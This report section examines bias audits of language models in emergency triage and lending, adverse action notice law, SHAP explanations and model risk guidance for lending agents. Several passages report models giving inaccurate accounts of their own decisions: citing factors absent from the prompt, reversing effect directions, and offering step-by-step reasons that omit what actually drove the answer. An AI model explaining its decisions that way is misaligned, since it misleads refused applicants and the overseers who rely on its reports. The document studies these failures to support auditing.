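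Young and Matthews treated any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, but the last column gives reason to doubt this. With the name, sex and age removed, the two versions of each case should have been identical, yet the answers from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still flipped about as often as before, or more often. Most of their flips were therefore probably noise. Young and Matthews measured the noise directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated cases changed. The evidence of DeepSeek's bias against women is still convincing, because noise should push about as many flips one way as the other.

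The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent in 91 pairs and the man's in 10. Delayed treatment of women with heart attacks is a known problem in human care, so a hospital would have good reason to test chest pain separately. In Gemini, the bias against women grew with patients' age and was largest at 65 or over.

Comparing triage levels with hospital admissions, a standard check, would have missed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients given the same level, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This check compares different women and men, so it doesn't show what the pair audit does, that the same patient might have received a different level as the opposite sex.

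All five models also rarely assigned the most urgent level to patients of either sex. Hospital staff had put 16.8% of the sampled patients at level 1, but Gemini put 1.6% there and rated 78% of the true level-1 patients as level 2. When asked to reason step by step, it chose level 1 in 93% of its answers, which would make triage useless. For a hospital, the underuse of level 1 is probably a more urgent problem than the average difference between the sexes.

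### Insurance, housing and arrival by ambulance

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used 352 records of children in an emergency department. They added one line at a time, stating a fact such as the child's race or lack of insurance, and told the models to ignore such facts. They excluded one of their ten models because its answers changed too much between identical runs.

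GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the same answers in all five runs of the unchanged records. When the researchers added a line about race or language, the model changed the triage level in 53% of cases. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B changed it in 19%, and a version of Qwen trained on triage cases and the levels nurses had assigned them changed it in 5%. When the researchers added that a child was having a seizure, the trained version made every case more urgent, so it had not simply learned to ignore added lines.

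These percentages overstate bias because the comparison was with a record that had no extra line. Merely adding that the family spoke English changed Qwen's level in 19.0% of cases. The difference between two added lines is more informative:

| Line added for Qwen2.5 7B | More urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Needs an interpreter | 17.1% | 8.8% |

Qwen moved children up the queue when their families needed an interpreter, and it moved homeless children up relative to those in stable housing. This might be reasonable caution when staff can't get a clear history, although the prompt had ruled out using either fact.

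Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested GPT-4o mini on 220 records with 32 background details, each worded favourably and unfavourably. For about three quarters of the details, the two wordings led to significantly different triage levels. Some details shifted the level in the same direction with either wording, which suggests that the topic may have mattered more than what the sentence said about it.

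Arrival by ambulance made the model rate patients as more urgent. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same triage level, so the model could favour white patients without using race. A scoring model with ambulance arrival as a feature could do the same. But ambulance arrival can be medically relevant, as can a recent discharge from hospital, also on Zhang's list. A hospital would have to check whether such facts predict how ill patients turn out to be before treating the model's use of them as bias.

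### How nurses compare

Nurses make biased triage decisions too. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be given too low an urgency rating. Studies like this compare different patients, and no one can present the same patient to a nurse twice with only the sex changed.

In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate the triage decisions recorded at Bordeaux University Hospital in France, then changed the patient's sex in 72,444 records the model hadn't trained on. If the nurses had rated women as less urgent, the model should have learned to do the same.

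The model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the less urgent level to the woman's version than to the man's. When the researchers repeated the work with records from the Boston hospital that Young and Matthews used, the gap was 2.2 points. By this measure, DeepSeek's net disadvantage to women was about twice what a model learned from that hospital's decisions, and Gemini's was slightly smaller.

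This is indirect evidence about nurses, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish bias at the bedside. In Bordeaux, the skew was clearest in cases that female nurses had triaged and close to zero in those that male nurses had triaged, which suggests that the model learned something from the nurses' decisions. But the way staff wrote the notes could also have affected it. When the researchers changed the patient's sex only in the notes, so that the record contradicted itself, the predictions became more urgent by a net 10 to 12 points whichever way they changed it. A clumsy edit can therefore have a much larger effect than the bias an audit is meant to detect.

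They also retrained the model on the Boston records after removing all references to sex. The difference between women's and men's average levels disappeared, and agreement with the recorded levels didn't fall (weighted kappa went from 0.603 to 0.627). At that hospital, a triage model apparently didn't need the patient's sex to match the staff's decisions.

### Whether instructions against bias work

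The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of their questions. With race still in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

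Agarwal and colleagues tested three instructions on their mortgage pairs. One told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one told it to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and one made it a fair lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points:

| Model | No instruction | Comply with the law | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
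|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Finance-trained Llama | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped every model, and the examiner role widened the gap in three of the four. The instructions also made the reasons for refusal vaguer. The models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group without an instruction, and in 35 with the instruction to comply with the law. A lender that checked only refusal rates could conclude that its new prompt had helped even though its explanations to minority applicants had got worse.

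In triage, telling models not to let demographics influence the decision had equally mixed results. It cut Gemini's net disadvantage to women from 1.7 to about 0.6 points but barely changed DeepSeek's. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1 Nano went from almost no bias to a net disadvantage to men of about 4.2 points, and its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

The instruction may have worked with GPT-4 Turbo because the test was easy, since the model had to ignore only a single line that named the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks found that in hiring, such instructions can stop working once the cases become realistic. An agent that reads letters and bank statements handles cases much closer to the realistic ones, so a lender shouldn't count on an instruction because it worked in a short prompt.

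Withholding the information works more reliably when it is possible. It removed nearly all of Gemini's flips and brought GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates close to those of real lenders. But removing age along with sex lowered DeepSeek's agreement with hospital staff from a weighted kappa of 0.535 to 0.446, because age matters medically. Withholding is hard for a lending agent because names and addresses appear on nearly every document, and the agent needs them to check that the documents belong to the applicant.

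Cook and Kazinnik changed the model itself, adding a "control vector" to counteract a pattern they had found in its internal activity that corresponded to race. This reduced the racial gap by a third on average and by up to 70%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a lender can use it with an open model but not with one it rents from a vendor.

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the audits signalled race. AgentFairBench used only names and found no significant lending gap, while Agarwal and colleagues stated the neighbourhood's minority share and found large gaps. These results are compatible. AgentFairBench used 12 loan files, far too few to detect a gap of 1.3 points like the one Bowen and colleagues found with names.

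Model size doesn't explain much of the difference between models. When Cook and Kazinnik gave two Llama models the full profile and stated the applicant's race, the larger model had a gap of 32 basis points and the smaller one had a gap of 5. Claude 3 Opus had a larger approval gap than Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model of the same generation. In Aljohani and colleagues' audit, neither size nor medical training reliably made a model more stable. Training on triage cases did, but only one model had that training. A frontier model isn't necessarily fair because it is more capable, and it doesn't necessarily share the biases of a small model from 2024.

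The results also depend on the type of case tested. After a line about race or language was added, GPT-OSS-120B changed its triage level for 53% of the real hospital records, but for only 26% of short cases in the style of a triage handbook. A vendor's audit on handbook-style cases could therefore find about half as many changes as would occur on a hospital's own records.

Finally, some audits count every change in a model's output as bias. Young and Matthews replaced patients' first names with others typical of the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. DeepSeek assigned a different urgency level in 9.9% of these pairs, almost as many as when Young and Matthews also changed the patient's sex. But the same-sex replacements raised and lowered urgency equally often, whereas when the sex changed, DeepSeek rated the woman's version less urgent about twice as often as the man's.

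## Can an agent give the true reasons for a refusal?

A US lender that refuses the translator's loan must explain why. An agent can write a clear, specific explanation in seconds, but the translator needs one that names what drove the decision. The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues gives one reason to doubt that an agent will do this, because a model in the audit blamed a credit history that the prompt didn't contain.

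### What US lenders must tell an applicant

A US lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days. The notice must either give the reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. They must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a passing score.

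Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, however, the notice may list "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The interpretations also state that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Under Regulation B, a credit scoring system is one that the lender has derived from data on past applicants and validated statistically, and any other system is "judgmental". A prompted agent would therefore probably count as judgmental, like a loan officer. In a judgmental system, the reasons given for a refusal must relate to the facts "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". This test is awkward to apply when an agent makes the decision instead of a person.

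If a lender uses both kinds of system, the reasons must come from the one the applicant failed. Suppose an applicant passes the translator's scoring, but an agent then recommends refusal. The lender must give the agent's reasons in the notice, not the applicant's weakest scores from the translator, so it needs to know why the agent recommended refusal.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that these rules were designed for notices that lenders write themselves. The rules leave open whether each reason from a language model must be traceable to a fact in the application, and who is accountable when the reasoning comes from a vendor's model. But Regulation B's accuracy requirement has no exception for machine-written text.

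### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 barred lenders from using a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022).

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons don't accurately or specifically describe the real ones. Venable (2023) quotes the example of a lender that considers only references from banks, which should write "insufficient bank references", not the form's "insufficient credit references". The law firm Skadden objected in *CFPB applies adverse action notification requirement* (2024) that the circular seemed to demand more detail than the forms.

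The Bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn on April 2, 2026. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because the Bureau is still reviewing the documents.

NCLC (2025) points out that the Bureau didn't criticise any particular document in the withdrawal, which left the statute, Regulation B and its official interpretations unchanged. The April 2026 rule changed other parts of the regulation, such as those on disparate impact and discouragement, according to CFPB's *Regulations and policy*. A lender therefore still breaks the rules if its notice gives irregular income as a reason when it played no part in the decision. The Bureau is less likely to act because it has cut back its enforcement, but applicants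 can still sue, and bank supervisors have their own powers.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

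The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A firm that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

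A lender with a scoring model can meet this standard by changing an input and reporting the new result. An agent's memo is easier to read than a formula, but it doesn't establish which principles the agent actually applied.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated calculating a score as such a decision where a lender relies heavily on it. A bank may therefore still owe an explanation if an employee approves nearly everything its agent recommends.

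Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people base on a high-risk system's output. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or triage emergency patients, but not ordinary lead scoring. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the EU has postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties.

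### How a scorecard yields reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. Suppose a lender requires 100 points out of a possible 140:

| Feature | Points available | Applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of card limits | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Total | 140 | 85 | 55 |

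The lender refuses this applicant and ranks the reasons by shortfall, with card use first. The ranking uses the same points as the decision, so it can't include a factor that wasn't scored. The lender can also tell the applicant that 15 more points for card use would have been enough.

The order of the reasons depends on the comparison, though. The official interpretations describe two methods, one comparing the applicant with the average for people who narrowly passed and the other with the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. Suppose people who narrowly passed averaged 27 points for card use, 43 for length of history and 30 for inquiries. The applicant is then 7 points below average on card use and 13 below on length of history, but above average on inquiries. The main reason is now the short credit history, and recent inquiries shouldn't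 appear on the notice.

### How SHAP values replace the points

A model with hundreds of decision trees has no points to subtract, so lenders often use SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the prediction. The translator's two-feature formula is simple enough to show how SHAP works. The formula gives the translator, who has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and one late payment, a 13.0% probability of default. It gives a typical borrower, with a ratio of 0.25 and no late payments, 4.5%. SHAP assigns each feature a share of that difference of 8.5 percentage points.

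It does this by switching the features from the typical borrower's values to the translator's, one at a time, in every possible order. It then averages the effects:

| Order of the switches | Added by the debt ratio | Added by the late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | 2.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Late payment first | 4.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 3.3 points | 5.1 points |

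The figures are rounded. The late payment is therefore the main reason. With 18 features there are 262,144 combinations of switched and unswitched values, so the software usually has to estimate the averages. It can use a faster method for tree-based models, and *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) names that method's efficiency as one reason SHAP became the standard.

SHAP values also depend on the typical borrower used for comparison. If that borrower has a debt ratio of 0.10 instead of 0.25, the applicant's debt ratio adds 5.6 points and the late payment 4.4, which reverses their order even though the translator and the formula are unchanged. A lender has to choose a sensible comparison and keep to it.

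*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* measured some of SHAP's other limits on a credit model that combined four tree-based programs with a neural network. It compared SHAP with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to slightly altered versions of the case. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but often ranked them in a different order, and LIME's top feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

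An explanation can also leave out an underlying reason when inputs are related. An applicant's history of default ranked sixteenth of the model's 17 inputs under SHAP, probably because the loan grade already reflected it. A notice based on these values might be faithful to the model but of little use to the applicant, because it could give "loan grade" as a reason without mentioning the old default behind it.

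A faithful reason can also rest on a wrong input. If the agent left one client out of the translator's income, as in the earlier example, a notice that cited the debt-to-income ratio would correctly describe the calculation. But the translator could easily miss the mistake unless the notice also gave the income figure, which Regulation B doesn't require.

### Language models as translators and guessers

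In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two jobs that a lender might give a language model, passing on a scoring model's reasons and working out those reasons itself. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on Lending Club loans with 24 features, then ran GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 of the loans. All tests used single calls.

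For the first job, the prompt listed the features in order of importance, and the language models had to return the list unchanged. They made one error in 3,000 answers, when Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name. This shows only that the models can copy a list. The answers contained no sentences and didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

For the second job, the language models saw the borrower's details and the scoring model's probability, but not the list. They had to name the four features that had mattered most to the scoring model. The table shows the average share they got right, with and without two solved examples in the prompt:

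| Scoring model | Language model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% |
| Logistic regression | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% |
| XGBoost | GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| XGBoost | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would get 17% right on average. Without examples, three of the six results were worse than that. Even the best combination, GPT-4-turbo with examples on the logistic regression, got all four right for only 13 of the 500 loans.

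The test was a little too strict, because some features nearly duplicate each other. For example, a language model was marked wrong if it named the loan's grade when the answer was the loan's sub-grade. Newer models may also be more accurate, but their answers would still be guesses, since a borrower's details don't reveal the weights of the scoring model. A lender that has those weights can calculate the reasons.

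### Turning the numbers into sentences

Writing an explanation is harder than copying a list of reasons, even when the prompt contains the right ones. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* gave Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the four factors that had most affected a credit model's prediction, and the direction of each effect. The credit model had put the probability of default at 94% for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture.

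| Factor | Effect in the credit model | Phi-2's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised the risk, by far the most | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
| Business venture | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |
| Income | Lowered the risk | Raised the risk |
| Age | Lowered the risk slightly | Raised the risk |

Phi-2 left out the obvious reason, a loan as large as the applicant's annual income, and got the direction of three factors' effects wrong. It also cited age, which wasn't among the four factors it had received. Age is a protected trait under ECOA, so a notice that named it could expose the lender to a discrimination claim even though its model hadn't based the refusal on age.

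The researchers suspect that Phi-2 relied on general ideas about credit, such as that venture loans are risky, instead of the figures in the prompt. In the credit model, income's effect went in its more common direction for only 53% of the applicants they examined, so a language model that assumes the usual effect would often be wrong.

This was a single case with a weak model, so it can't show how often such errors happen. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a much better example, though also a single case, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model's letter to a refused applicant matched the SHAP values in full, including their order and direction. The main reason was a requested term of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 among approved applicants.

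A lender can check such letters automatically before sending them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* proposes checking that every factor in the letter was in the prompt's list, that each factor's direction is right, and that the most important factor is included. If a letter fails, the lender sends a standard template instead. These checks would have blocked Phi-2's explanation. They cost so little to run that a lender should probably use them even with a far better language model.

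Zandi, Kostesku and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Credit Risk with Large Language Models*, studied explanations on a larger scale, using loan data from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys US mortgages. They had three language models explain predictions from XGBoost, from a model that learns from a network, and from a combination of the two. A small language model and a large one were trained for the task, and the third, Gemini 2.5, was not.

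How well the texts matched the evidence depended more on the scoring model and attribution method than on the language model. A lender with poor explanations may therefore gain more from better attributions than from a better language model. The texts reliably named the influential factors but were less reliable about whether each one raised or lowered the score. A US lender could avoid some of these errors by listing only the factors, as Regulation B allows, although "income" is less informative to an applicant than "income too low for this loan".

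Zandi and colleagues also had credit professionals and other readers judge explanations from the combined model, and the professionals applied stricter standards of evidence. Most applicants aren't credit professionals, so they may be less likely to notice a false reason. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* cites a survey in which more than 90% of non-experts found language models' accounts of SHAP values convincing, which is good only if the accounts are accurate.

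### An agent's reasons for its own decision

In all these tests, a scoring model made the prediction, so the researchers had a list of reasons to compare the text with. When an agent decides, the same language model also writes the reasons, and nothing guarantees that they match what drove the decision. If the agent writes "refuse" first, it then writes a justification for refusing. Even if it reasons first, the decision can be influenced by anything else in the file as well as by the reasoning, including things the memo never mentions.

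*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that step-by-step explanations can mislead. In one of their tests, the correct option in every solved example was "A". The language models then chose "A" more often on new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* looked for similar mismatches in lending. The researchers calculated SHAP values for three small language models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) and for LightGBM, a tree-based scoring model, all using the same 21 features. The language models relied most on the loan's grade, while LightGBM relied most on the finer sub-grade. The length of the loan was LightGBM's third most important feature, but the language models hardly used it.

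The researchers also asked the language models whether each feature counted for or against repayment. All three answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counted against it. But Gemma's SHAP values suggested that a high ratio raised its estimate of repayment. A refusal letter based on Gemma's answer could therefore have given a high ratio as a reason for refusal when it had helped the applicant.

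The paper concludes that the models' explanations often fail to match the SHAP values, but this conclusion goes somewhat further than its detailed evidence. It compares explanations with SHAP values closely for only two features, and the clear mismatch is in Gemma's explanation of the debt ratio. The models also described each feature's general effect, whereas a notice has to explain one person's refusal. The study shows that a model can misdescribe itself, but not how often this would happen in real notices. Like the other studies of language models' explanations here, it used single calls on tables, and none of them tested an agent that reads documents and asks questions.

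Calculating SHAP values for an agent would be expensive. The study used about 440 calls to the language model for each loan. If one run of a lending agent costs $1, the calculation would cost about $440 per application, or about 3% of the translator's $15,000 loan. It is also unclear how to apply the method to documents, because putting a typical borrower's income into a year of someone else's bank statements is harder than replacing one number in a table.

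### Changing the stated reason and rerunning the case

A lender can test an agent's reasons more cheaply by changing only the facts that the agent blamed. Suppose the agent refuses the translator because of irregular income. The lender makes copies of the file with one fact altered in each and runs every version 20 times, because the agent's answers vary. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

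| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Income made regular | 17 |
| Late payment removed | 15 |
| Transfers to relatives abroad removed | 4 |

Regular income would hardly have helped the applicant, so the agent's stated reason for the refusal was unfaithful. The agent was mostly reacting to the transfers abroad, which it may never have mentioned. The lender would discover this only by also changing a fact that the agent hadn't cited, so the lender needs its own list of facts to test.

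The test can miss a factor that matters when an applicant has several serious problems. In the translator's formula, someone with a debt ratio of 0.60 and three late payments has a 52% probability of default. Lowering only the ratio, to 0.25, reduces this to 28%, and removing only the late payments reduces it to 12%. Both results are still above the 10% threshold, so a test that counted only refusals would miss both factors, while comparing the probabilities shows that each one matters. If the agent gives no probability, the lender can change both facts together.

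As in a pair audit, the altered documents must agree with each other, or the agent may refuse the file because of the contradiction.

Testing one refusal with the four versions in the table takes 80 runs, or $80 at $1 a run. Testing a random sample of 300 refusals would cost $24,000. This would show how often the agent's reasons pass the test, but Regulation B requires each notice to be accurate, and a good average wouldn't guarantee that. A lender with a scoring model can run the same test on every refusal almost for free.

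Loan officers can also be wrong about their own reasons, and lenders have always had to take their word for it. Lenders can reasonably demand more from an agent because, unlike a loan officer, it can judge a file again with one fact changed and no memory of the first time. They can repeat this test as often as they are willing to pay for.

### Whether a conversation helps

Supporters of agents can reply that a list of four factors isn't much of an explanation either. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to take a more decision-focused approach to explaining language models that uses their distinctive features. An agent can answer follow-up questions, explain unfamiliar terms and suggest what to change.

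*A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) illustrates how this could work. In one example, SHAP values show that a credit score of 580 hurt an applicant most, followed by an income of $28,000 and debts of $10,000, while the length of employment helped. A language model explains these values and clarifies whatever the applicant doesn't understand. In another, the system describes a similar applicant and a contrasting one who would have got a different decision.

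This would probably be much more helpful than a standard notice. But in the credit score example, a scoring model produces the reasons and the language model only explains them. The translator could get equally solid advice from that setup. To get below the 10% threshold, the translator would need to cut monthly debt payments from $1,600 to about $1,200. A language model that can rerun the formula can calculate this during the conversation, and the lender can verify it.

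If the agent made the decision itself, its advice may be as unreliable as its reasons. Suppose it tells the translator to come back with six months of regular income, when it actually refused because of the transfers abroad. The translator turns down irregular work, waits half a year and is refused again. A vague notice might have prompted the translator to complain or try another lender. A friendly and convincing false reason makes that less likely, and it also hides possible discrimination.

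A conversation can still help even if the agent gives the wrong reasons, because it lets applicants correct the file. The agent could ask whether any of the listed debts have been paid off, and the translator would mention the car loan. This is a good reason for the agent to ask before the decision, when the answer can still change it.

The lender could also promise to honour the agent's advice. If the agent tells the translator to reduce monthly debt payments to $1,200, the lender would approve the loan once that happens, provided nothing else in the file has got worse. With a scoring model, the lender knows the risk it would be accepting, but with an agent it would first have to rerun the case with the lower payments and check that the agent approves it.

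## Do existing audit rules work on agents?

US bank supervisors expect banks to validate, monitor and govern the models they use in decisions. They call this model risk management, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is the current version. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so a lending agent falls outside it. But its three main tests are still the obvious place to start:

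- Conceptual soundness: do the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose?
- Outcomes analysis: do its predictions match what happened?
- Ongoing monitoring: does it still work as products, customers and markets change?

A bank can run all three tests on the translator's formula, using its two weights and the file of old loans.

### Conceptual soundness

Part of this test is easy to apply to an agent. A validator can read the prompt, list the tools and check that the agent searches the current lending policy. Many of the agent's steps also have right answers, so staff can, for example, reread 300 files and count how often the agent recorded the wrong income.

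The agent's final judgement is much harder to validate. Under the guidance, a bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. This is realistic for a credit score, because the vendor can describe the loans used to develop it. But the bank couldn't tell from even a complete list of a language model's training text how much a late payment would count against an applicant.

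For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance accepts interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. The bank could run the agent and its old formula on the same 2,000 past applications and see which one better separates the applicants who defaulted from those who repaid. A good result would show that the agent worked on those applications but not why, so the bank would have less reason to trust it with unfamiliar cases.

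The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. A second language model can help these experts read files but shouldn't replace them, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

In principle, this test carries over to agents best because it doesn't depend on how the agent reached its prediction. But the bank needs the agent to give a probability for every application.

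The main problem is that the vendor may replace the language model long before the outcomes of its decisions are known. Suppose a lender makes 12,000 loans over two years, and its vendor replaces the model every four months. Each of the six versions of the agent approves about 2,000 loans. If 10% of the borrowers default, the lender can measure the overall default rate to within about half a percentage point, but that rate is an average over all six versions. For any one version, the margin is about 1.3 points.

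The lender can avoid frequent changes by paying for a fixed version of the model, if the vendor offers one, or by running an open model on its own computers. It can also test each new version on old files and recalibrate it.

### Monitoring a system that changes

Monitoring a scoring model mostly means watching the applicants and the economy. With an agent, the bank also has to watch the agent:

| What changes | Who changes it | What the bank can do |
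|---|---|---|
| The language model | The vendor, sometimes without notice | Rerun a fixed set of old files before switching, or at regular intervals |
| The prompt | The bank's staff | Require approval, then rerun the same files |
| A tool or document format | The bank or a supplier | Compare a sample of extracted figures with the documents |
| The lending policy that the agent searches | The bank's staff | Rerun files that the new policy affects |
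| The answer, with everything else the same | Nobody | Run the same file more than once |

Under the guidance, a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis. Extending a scoring model usually takes a development project, but an employee can extend an agent by adding a sentence to its prompt, such as an instruction to assess car loans as well as mortgages. A bank should therefore control who can edit the prompt as strictly as it controls who can change a scoring model's weights.

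A bank should also consider risks that several models share. If the same language model assesses loans, checks for fraud and writes refusal letters, one update can change all three on the same day.

### How many repeated runs are enough

Validators of a fixed formula can assume that the same file will always get the same decision. Morla and colleagues found that a language model's answer to the same input can vary even when the task takes a single call. An agent takes more steps, so its runs have more chances to diverge.

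Suppose that rerunning an application changes the decision 2% of the time. At a lender with 50,000 applications a year, about 1,000 applicants would have got a different answer on another run. The chance that n reruns show no change is 0.98^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, the bank needs:

1 − 0.98^n ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3

So it has to rerun 149 applications and compare each result with the original decision. The number rises quickly for rarer changes:

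| True rate of changed decisions | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An auditor who reruns 20 files and sees no change has learned little, because at a 2% rate this happens two times in three.

The bank should rerun 149 different files rather than one file 149 times, because most of the variation is probably in borderline cases. Suppose one file in nine is borderline, and the agent refuses each of these on 10% of its runs but always makes the same decision on each of the other files. Rerunning a borderline file will then change the decision 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which averages to 2% across all files. If the bank can identify the borderline files in advance, it needs to rerun only 16 of them.

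Measuring the rate of changes takes far more reruns than detecting a single change. At a true rate of 2%, 149 reruns produce three changes on average, but getting one or five wouldn't be unusual. The bank needs about 3,000 reruns to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point.

To test a vendor's update, the bank has to account for how often the old version gives different results on the same file. Suppose two runs of the old version disagree on 2% of files, while the old and new versions disagree on 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 1,140 files for each comparison. With two runs per file, the test takes 4,560 runs and costs about $4,600 at $1 a run. A large lender can easily afford that several times a year.

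The bank can also reduce the variation by running each application three times and taking the majority decision. If the agent refuses an application in 10% of single runs, the majority decision will be a refusal 2.8% of the time. The chance that repeating the process changes the answer falls from 18% to 5.4%, at three times the cost. This makes the agent more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

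The April guidance doesn't set a limit on how often decisions may change, so each bank has to choose its own.

### What the April 2026 guidance left out

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the guidance on April 17, 2026. The Fed calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced 2011 guidance that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, many people considered too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

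The exclusion of agents matters less than it seems, because the guidance isn't binding for scoring models either. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But the guidance does describe good validation for a scoring model, and it has no equivalent description for an agent.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes fixed rules. In a hybrid arrangement, it therefore covers the scoring model but not the agent that reads the applicant's income, the policy rules that apply the threshold or the language model that drafts the letter. If the agent misreads the income, the error arises outside the guidance's scope but still enters the scoring model. A careful bank would still catch some of these errors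 when it checks the model's inputs.

It is also unclear how the guidance applies to a small language model that a lender has trained on its own loans. The principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but the guidance doesn't define those terms. Li Auto's asLLR, for example, uses a language model designed to generate text, but it returns a purchase probability. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the 2011 guidance defined a model more broadly. That definition included methods with qualitative inputs as long as the output was quantitative, so it would probably have covered an agent that gave a probability of default.

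Banks that use agents still have legal duties. Supervisors can act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to a footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Lenders must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, and some states enforce disparate impact rules. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still address the risks of generative and agentic AI.

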